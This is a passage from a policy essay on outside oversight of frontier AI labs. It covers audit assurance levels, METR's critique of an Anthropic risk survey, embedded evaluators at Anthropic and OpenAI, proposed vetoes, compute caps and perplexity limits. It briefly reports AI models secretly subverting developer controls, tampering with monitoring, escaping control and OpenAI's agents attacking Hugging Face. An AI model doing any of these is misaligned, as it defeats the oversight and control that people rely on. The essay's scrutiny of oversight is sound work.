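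The fix may well have worked, but as Transformer pointed out, the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and nothing obliged the company to listen to the institute. A useful veto could have been as limited as requiring the body that found the flaw to confirm the fix, which might have delayed the release by only days or weeks.

### Auditing the company as well as the model

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, led the most detailed proposal for better outside audits. His co-authors included staff of METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and GovAI, though not every author endorses every claim. The proposal defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information.

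Advocates of company-wide audits argue that a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the lab that built it. An auditor might show that a lab's main product is well controlled while staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. Or the public product might have excellent filters while the lab stores the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) insecurely. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters.

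The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, and some internal documents | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Samples of training logs, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
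| AAL-3 | Several years | The inside of every model, relevant internal messages and all relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and sites, with inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call these cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4, the highest level, infeasible. AAL-4 borrows from arms control because they think countries may one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement.

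None of the four levels gives an auditor the power to hold back a model. An auditor who finds a serious problem reports it, and customers, insurers, investors and regulators decide how to respond. Brundage and colleagues compare this to product testing, where manufacturers pay for a safety certificate because many buyers avoid goods without one. An AI certificate would lapse when the model or its safeguards changed materially, and auditors would assume the worst if a company refused them access without a good reason.

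Under the four-part test, the proposal changes who judges a model but leaves others to decide what happens as a result. That may be enough for ordinary failures, because a business has good reason to avoid a model that deletes its files. It has much less reason to avoid one that could help a stranger build a biological weapon, since most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A certificate is therefore a weak substitute for a veto in the cases that worry safety groups most.

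The proposal is stricter about independence. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and no auditing firm should depend heavily on one client. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company should pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They also cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where regulators had left too much of the certification to the company.

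### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

A published review has more force than a private test because readers can see where the outsider disagreed. For example, Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support this argument.

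Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they were no longer very informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

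METR found several problems with the survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as sixteen who put it at 1%. The survey also opened by stating that Anthropic would use the results to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

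Five employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic followed up with them. Four then chose the lowest answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted this as a no. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, though it received only summaries of them. It also noted that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers were inconvenient.

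METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but a model could be dangerous before that point. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research.

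The changes that followed were small. METR expected Anthropic to make two corrections, acknowledging the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the tool improvements. On 27 April, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review, one of the Risk Report as it stood and one that assumed these corrections, and advised readers to use the first. It also recommended larger surveys, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. Anthropic kept selling the model throughout.

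Under the terms of this trial, Anthropic had a general veto over publication of the review, but it did not use it and requested no redactions. METR was free to say from the start that a review was under way, so it would have raised questions if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted companies' control over future reviews to be limited to redactions, and Anthropic agreed to this within months.

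The case gives some support to both sides of the argument over vetoes. If METR had been able to block the release in February, it would have had to decide without the evidence from months of public use. METR wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion and asked for much more information. It might therefore have delayed a model that turned out not to pose this danger.

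But much of the missing evidence was easy to collect. Anthropic could have run a better survey in a few weeks, and a lab that can't release a model until the evidence is adequate has a strong reason to collect it. Anthropic could have used the same weak survey for a much more dangerous model.

### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Otherwise, Anthropic's staff could talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to the company's announcement,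 quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. These terms are better than those of the spring review. If Anthropic redacts too much, METR has some protection because it can warn readers that the missing material matters.

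Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that labs allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. METR presumably knew by then much of what Anthropic would accept, so the proposal may have been aimed more at the other labs.

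METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic gives outside evaluators three tiers of access. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, was in that tier when it began reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked that summer.

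Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because METR reports to the public, while a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to the comparison with bank examiners. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. Large banks get teams of rotating examiners and have decades of practice, whereas METR's team would have to read a lab's internal output while designing its own tests. He still preferred the arrangement to nothing. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement the best news he had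 seen all week.

### OpenAI's assessors and Altman's pledge

Altman had similarly promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI then fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three said the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out on safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni said OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing company secrets.

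The three worried that OpenAI would retreat from its promise, and Balesni feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. Balesni's fear proved wrong on 16 November, when OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other assessors. These were Apollo Research and two organisations that study what happens inside AI models, Transluce and Goodfire.

Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will help debug training runs, mainly for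 OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

Apollo Research has published the most detail about its terms, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will assess four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting its controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
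- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Six people working for four months have roughly 500 working days between them, or about 125 for each of the four claims. That might be enough to find a serious flaw in one claim, but it is probably not enough to establish that all four are true.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. According to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI can also limit access for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property.

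The strictest limit is that Apollo Research can't publish information from a discussion with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training, Apollo Research can report this if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI confirms the remark. Otherwise, it can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. At Anthropic, METR could probably publish the same remark, because a switched-off monitor does not obviously fall into any category that Anthropic can redact.

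The rule has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may misremember and a published rumour is hard to correct. But it gives OpenAI control over the facts that are hardest to find in documents.

| | METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report, spring 2026 | METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Apollo Research inside OpenAI, announced November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | A small team | Six | Six |
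| Duration | About seven weeks | No end date reported | Four months |
| Access | Extra internal documents, and answers to questions | Internal systems, on a par with Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, records and staff |
| Right to publish | Yes, unless Anthropic vetoed it | Yes, without approval | Yes, except for staff remarks that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms |
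| Redactions | Sensitive information; METR could say that redactions had happened | Narrow categories; METR can dispute them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo Research can explain the effect |
| Power over release | None | None | None |

Critics compared these terms with Altman's statements. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may deter employees from raising complaints about management.

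Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the announcement showed that Altman's promise was "an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz agreed that the terms did not meet the promise, but he also thought people should be glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for valuable work.

OpenAI defended the arrangement, saying it gives assessors deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. It told Boise State Public Radio that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask OpenAI for statements about things they learn informally.

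This is a fair defence of a first phase, and OpenAI's terms go well beyond the tests of 2023. They still give much narrower access than that of an ordinary OpenAI employee, who doesn't need permission to talk to a colleague. By the four-part test, OpenAI weakened Altman's pledge within about two months of his making it.

### What happens if an evaluator says no

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced that its evaluators would have any power to hold back a model. If METR published a finding that Anthropic's newest model is dangerous, Anthropic could still release it the same day. Anthropic would be embarrassed, and customers, employees and legislators might react, but the company would still make the decision, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

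The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

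The Accord may nevertheless have shaped what OpenAI did. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it said their work supported its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge, and took this as a sign that OpenAI was measuring itself against the weaker promise. The independent assessments of safety controls in the Accord are much easier to provide than the employee-like access Altman pledged. An agreement among all the main companies can therefore lower the standard for a company that had promised more.

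### The arguments over a private veto

METR said in a 2024 post that it had not audited the labs' models. It was describing the powers it lacked, and it asked in the same post for a more formal role, so the statement does not seem to count against a private veto.

Capacity is a more serious objection. METR's review of one section of one Risk Report took about seven weeks from its official start to the final drafts, slightly longer than the 48 days between two of Anthropic's releases in autumn 2026. A single team that had to approve every model from every lab would quickly fall behind, which would either delay releases or make the reviews superficial. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can grow, but few people have the necessary skills and the labs want to hire them too.

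A veto holder wouldn't have to search for every flaw, though. If a lab couldn't release a model until it had made an adequate case, most of the work would fall on the lab. The outside body would read the case, check a sample of the evidence and say what was missing. METR did roughly this in the spring, and it didn't have to audit the whole company to find the problems with the survey.

Another question is who would hold the veto holder to account. A non-profit that could stop a release would make decisions affecting millions of customers who couldn't vote it out. Reuters quoted experts who doubted the evaluators' independence even without a veto, because the labs choose who does the reviews. If a lab could also choose who held the veto, it would have a strong reason to pick a lenient body, and that body would have a reason to stay lenient if it expected to be replaced otherwise.

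Public oversight could deal with part of this. Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors under a body like the one that supervises American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They prefer private auditors because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. The same structure could support a veto if a public body approved the veto holders, assigned them to labs and heard appeals.

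Any body with a veto will make mistakes. Suppose the labs want to release 20 models in a year, one of them dangerous, and the body blocks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. On average it would block 0.9 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones, so the labs could truthfully complain that about two-thirds of its refusals were wrong. The veto would still be worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model did more than about twice as much damage as delaying a harmless one. The ratio of damage is presumably far higher for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

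False alarms would hurt a private evaluator more than they hurt the public. Each time it wrongly blocked a release, it would annoy the lab that gives it access, while a disaster it failed to prevent might never be traced to its decision. A veto could also make the lab more guarded, because staff might speak freely to an adviser who can criticise them but not to one who can cancel their launch. These are reasons to think a veto works badly when it depends on a voluntary contract.

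A lab that alone accepted a veto could also fall behind its rivals, but a veto that expired after four weeks would rarely make a leading lab lose its lead. The argument against pausing alone has the same weakness. Four weeks would also have given the UK's institute time to test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and the lab could still have released the model once the veto expired. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced even a limited power of this kind for its evaluators.

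### Amodei's request for a government veto

The most clearly worded proposal for a power to block releases came from the head of a lab. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that laws requiring labs to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. He wanted the US government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory tests and audits, and to be able to have a model's release "blocked or reversed" if the model failed to meet high safety standards.

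Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. They could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then "block or deter" deployment if it found the risks unacceptable based on the tests.

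This answers several objections to a private veto. Private experts could do the testing, but a public authority would make the decision. Every lab above the threshold would face the same rule, so a careful company wouldn't fall behind a careless domestic rival. Companies also couldn't pick a friendlier evaluator unless the government let them choose among the authorised ones, which Amodei doesn't rule out. That would create the problem Brundage and colleagues describe in financial auditing.

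By the four-part test, Amodei's version is stricter than anything Anthropic has granted METR. The government is the judge, and a lab gets no exemption if a rival releases something similar. The consequence is less certain, because "deter" could mean a fine that a rich company would pay. Amodei also wanted limits on the government. It could block a model only because of the four dangers, and the law would have to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, since any government with a veto could use it to reward its friends.

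The June proposal had a large gap because it covered only deployment, and a lab can use a model to speed up its own research for months before selling it. Automated research was one of the four dangers on Amodei's list, and blocking a release would do little to prevent it. The capability limits he proposed in November went further, since they covered training as well as deployment.

Amodei explains the timing by saying that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what the risks would look like, so legislators would probably have imposed costly rules that missed the real dangers. Like his objection to the 2023 letter, this is a stronger argument against requiring tests by law than against setting up outside testers. METR was already asking for formal arrangements in 2024, but it didn't get employee-level access to Anthropic until October 2026, four months after Amodei called for compulsory outside testing.

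## Hard caps on computing power

Under Amodei's plan, a government would have to judge how dangerous a model was before blocking it. A compute cap, a ceiling on the computing power used to train or run a model, avoids that judgement. Inspectors would count chips and hours, and a model over the limit would be illegal however well it did on safety tests. No frontier lab appears to have publicly accepted such a cap for itself. Some of the same thresholds have become law, but only to decide which models the rules cover.

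### How to count training compute

Engineers measure computing power in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and speed in FLOP per second. The compute used to train a model is roughly the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that speed the lab achieves in practice (its utilisation), times the length of the run.

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the kind of arithmetic that labs commonly use for training. Suppose a lab runs 100,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

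100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Meta reported that it trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s, a run that would take about ten weeks at the same utilisation. OpenAI never published a figure for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and several times 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3. Outsiders make such estimates by applying the same formula to whatever they know about a lab's chips and training dates, so they can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A regulator with access to the lab's records could make a much more accurate estimate.

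Few companies make the chips, as Tegmark noted in 2023. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats this narrow supply chain as a source of leverage for governments, but expresses doubt that an international agreement to hold AI back is feasible.

### Where the proposals set the ceiling

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues for caps on computing power in his 2025 essay Keep The Future Human. He suggests at most 10^27 FLOP to train a model and 10^20 FLOP per second to run it. He thinks the limits should be "as unambiguous as possible", because each country has to be sure that its rivals are complying. Governments would impose the caps, ideally after an agreement that included the United States and China, and enforce them partly through security features built into the chips. He also proposes standard tracking of compute, strict legal liability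 for the most dangerous kinds of system, and safety rules that get tougher with the level of risk.

In November 2025, MIRI published a much stricter proposal, a draft international agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any later training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a facility that inspectors could monitor. A group of 16 H100s, the largest allowed outside such a facility, would need nearly five years at 40% utilisation to reach 10^24 FLOP. Members could also act against a country that was about to build superintelligence, including by disabling its facilities as a last resort.

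ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), uses compute as a proxy for a model's general capability. National regulators would license large training runs and data centres, and a treaty would set common compute caps that an international body could lower over time.

These plans rely on governments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) proposes one that companies could start themselves. Larsen and Dean work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They would limit capabilities research, meaning work that makes a company's AI more capable, to 15% of the company's compute. The rest could go to customers, safety research and filters against misuse, and the company's total compute would not be limited.

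Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it as capabilities work or something else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In the proposal's example, the share spent on capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share that serves customers rises to 51%. A lab short of chips for its customers might therefore recover some of the cost of slowing down, which it could not do under a pause or a ceiling on training.

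Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the point at which AI rapidly improves itself by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. Because the cap limits a share of compute, it also allows more capabilities work as a company grows. A lab that cut capabilities work from 66% to 15% of its compute could return to the original amount once its total compute had grown to 4.4 times its starting level, which would take just over two years if the total doubled every year.

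### What the labs said about limits on compute

OpenAI came closest to endorsing a limit in February 2023, before the campaign for caps had properly begun. In a statement that the pause letter later quoted, it wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". But OpenAI gave no rate, date or ceiling.

That May, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much AI's abilities grew each year. They had moved from computing power, which outsiders can count, to ability, which is much harder to measure. They also wanted strict oversight only for systems near superintelligence, and warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts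 on how to control a superintelligence*.

Anthropic's Amodei considered a cap more directly in his second essay on pacing the frontier, where he weighed a legal limit on the compute that companies devote to expanding AI's capabilities, according to UA.News. Larsen and Dean had proposed something similar less than two weeks earlier. Amodei chose capability limits instead and suggested that an agency such as CAISSI, the US government's AI standards centre, set them. He gave no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

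There is a good case for Amodei's preference for a capability threshold. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and a compute ceiling would stop a harmless medical model along with one that helps people build weapons. But a capability threshold depends on tests, and the labs' own safety frameworks have shown how open those are to dispute. Compute can be planned and checked before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. Amodei's version could also replace an exact limit with one that an agency has to negotiate with each lab.

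The labs declined to cap their own computing power. Anthropic's former rule of testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute came closest to using compute as a trigger, but it led to more tests and never to a halt.

### The same numbers as legal triggers

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk, and can continue training. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air that is hostile to Anthropic, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model.

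The table shows how long the example cluster of 100,000 H100s would take to reach each number.

| Training compute | Where it appears | What happens above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | Training is illegal | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The developer has extra safety duties | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York laws | The developer has to meet transparency and safety rules | 29 days |
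| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre's cap | Training is illegal | 290 days |

A low computing threshold stops development early when it is a cap, but in a coverage rule it only applies the rule to more companies, without stopping any of them.

The argument over Anthropic's draft bill was of the second kind. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused the company's lobbyists of promoting a threshold of 10^25 FLOP when frontier models use about 10^27. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports his complaint that the rule would burden start-ups, including those that only adapt an open model of that size. He called this obvious regulatory capture, meaning that a company was shaping rules to hurt its competitors.

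Sacks has a point about the threshold. If he is right about current models, a threshold of 10^25 covers models trained with a hundredth of the compute used at the frontier, while Amodei had said that the regulation he supported applied entirely or mostly to frontier companies. Mowshowitz, who wants strict rules, shares the concern. He wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that several model bills had set their compute thresholds too low, and that he had said so at the time. But a rule can also exempt small companies by revenue, so you can't tell from the compute threshold alone how much a start-up would have to do.

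When Aguirre proposed his cap of 10^27 FLOP in early 2025, it was above the computation used for any publicly known model. If frontier models now use that much, as Sacks estimates, the cap would block the next generation, and labs would have far more to lose by accepting it than they did then.

### Whether better algorithms would defeat a cap

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling because researchers find better ways to train models. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that this requirement halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14, based on models from 2012 to 2023. The pace may have changed since then, especially now that AI does some of the research.

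At that rate, 10^27 FLOP would achieve as much after two years as 8 × 10^27 did when the cap began. This weakens a cap but doesn't make it useless. Before 2024, labs were roughly quadrupling the compute in their largest training runs each year. Two more years of that growth would multiply compute by 16 and, with the eightfold gain from algorithms, effective compute by 128, whereas labs under a cap would get only the eightfold gain.

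To hold AI abilities constant, governments would have to lower the ceiling from 10^27 to about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP after two years, and keep lowering it after that. ControlAI's plan allows for this, but it might be politically difficult because it would eventually prevent companies from replacing models that people already use. MIRI's draft would instead restrict research into better algorithms, which goes much further than counting chips and would require governments to police what scientists study.

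Larsen and Dean's cap deals with the problem more neatly. Finding better algorithms takes experiments that use a lot of compute, and they count these experiments as capabilities work, so their 15% limit would slow the improvement of algorithms as well as training. But classifying the work would be difficult. They admit that they can't crisply define capabilities work and that there are many edge cases, such as safety research that also makes a model more useful.

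The forum post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) makes a much stronger version of the efficiency objection. It gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of the time could run a human-level AI, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. Such a PC runs at less than a millionth of Aguirre's limit for running a model. If the guess is right, no limit on data centres could stop people from running such a system once they had it. But somebody would have to train it first, and the estimate is one person's intuition about an algorithm that nobody had found. It is a better argument for acting before the algorithm exists than for giving up on limits.

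### Compute that a training cap would miss

Labs increasingly improve models after the main training run, both through reinforcement learning and by letting them reason for longer when answering questions. A cap on the main run alone would not cover either method. MIRI's separate limit on later training covers reinforcement learning, and California's law also counts later modifications towards its 10^26 FLOP threshold.

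Aguirre's limit on how fast a model can run is meant to cover long reasoning. His counting rules, in an appendix to Keep The Future Human, include every computation that could have affected a model's output, from preparing the data and training the model to answering the question. If another AI model produced some of the data, its compute counts too, and so on back to the point where a person significantly changed the material.

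For example, suppose a lab trains model A with 9 × 10^26 FLOP, uses A to write training data, and trains model B on that data with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Each run is below the 10^27 cap. Under Aguirre's rule, A's compute counts toward B's total, bringing it to at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, so B would be illegal. Without this rule, a lab could get a better model by splitting the work into legal pieces.

However, the lab could hire people to edit A's data and claim that they had changed it significantly. An inspector would have to decide how much editing was enough. Aguirre wanted a limit that required almost no judgement. His proposal comes close for a single training run, but inspectors would still have to use their judgement when models help to build each other.

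The same problem affects audits of total compute. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If this means 6% of the company's compute, a lab that reported 15% for capabilities work might really be using 21%. That would still be less than a third of the 66% in their example, so an imperfect audit would verify most of the slowdown.

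### Rivals in other countries

A cap that applies only in the United States would give foreign labs an advantage. The Hot Air post argues that Amodei's proposed law would have this effect. It cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November 2026. One index may not reflect a model's full range of abilities, but the gap seems too small for the United States to rely on a comfortable lead.

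Aguirre and MIRI avoid the problem in principle by asking the main powers to act together. Verifying compliance would still be difficult, and how difficult depends heavily on where the ceiling is. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s for most of a year and around 140 megawatts of power, including cooling and other equipment. A secret run of 10^24 FLOP would take 1,000 H100s for a month and about 1.4 megawatts, so it could fit in an ordinary commercial building. MIRI's ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's and leaves a much larger safety margin, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to track small groups of chips all over the world.

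*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, imagined international coordination before serious domestic rules, but the group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei makes a similar argument about his own plan. Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He is replying to people who oppose any domestic slowdown, so his argument would support a temporary cap on compute just as well as it supports his capability thresholds, though it wouldn't support a permanent cap in one country.

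### The OpenAI memo on limits to superintelligence

Altman and Brockman's memo "People must remain in control of the future", published on 30 November 2026, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. These limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds.

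They argued that even an AI with the right values could escape human control if it was too far beyond human understanding. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up that control, and called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. This is closer to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement than anything OpenAI had said in response to it. But the institute wanted a ban until scientists agreed superintelligence could be built safely, while the memo would let development continue up to each limit.

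The memo proposes a common numerical limit for all labs, which gives it some of the main features of a compute cap. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman said OpenAI had incurred a "real competitive cost" when it halted work on its most capable models in September without knowing what rival labs were doing.

They chose perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score is better. A model that on average gives the right piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations.

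Perplexity has one advantage over compute, because a perplexity threshold doesn't need constant adjustment as better algorithms let labs reach a lower perplexity with the same number of FLOP. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Perplexity is a worse measure in other ways. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who set out the idea on 22 November, admitted that it is hard to compare between labs. Suppose two labs' models both give a word a probability of one in 16. If one lab treats the word as a single piece of text, it records a perplexity of 16. If the other splits the word into two pieces, each with a probability of one in four, it records 4. Labs could fix this by agreeing on how to count and on a set of test texts, but someone outside the labs would have to keep those texts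 secret.

Pachocki also admitted that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A lab could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable while staying at the same perplexity. A cap on the main training run would leave the same gap. OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity figures over time despite their commercial sensitivity, but outsiders can't check them because OpenAI calculates them with internal code.

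Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. But they don't say where that threshold is, who would verify that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They propose a limit on how far AI may surpass people, but give no way to compare a model's perplexity with human ability. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they concede labs would need some judgement to apply the criteria, and that they think labs shouldn't decide alone how far AI may go. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

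Under the four-part test, the memo's trigger has no set value, no judge is named, the consequence includes no penalty, and the limit can rise as confidence in safety grows. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* notes that OpenAI wanted the standards set collectively, but the memo gives governments no specific role. In 2023 Altman and Brockman had at least suggested that an international agency should inspect the most powerful projects.

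## Proposals written into bills, and what the labs had removed

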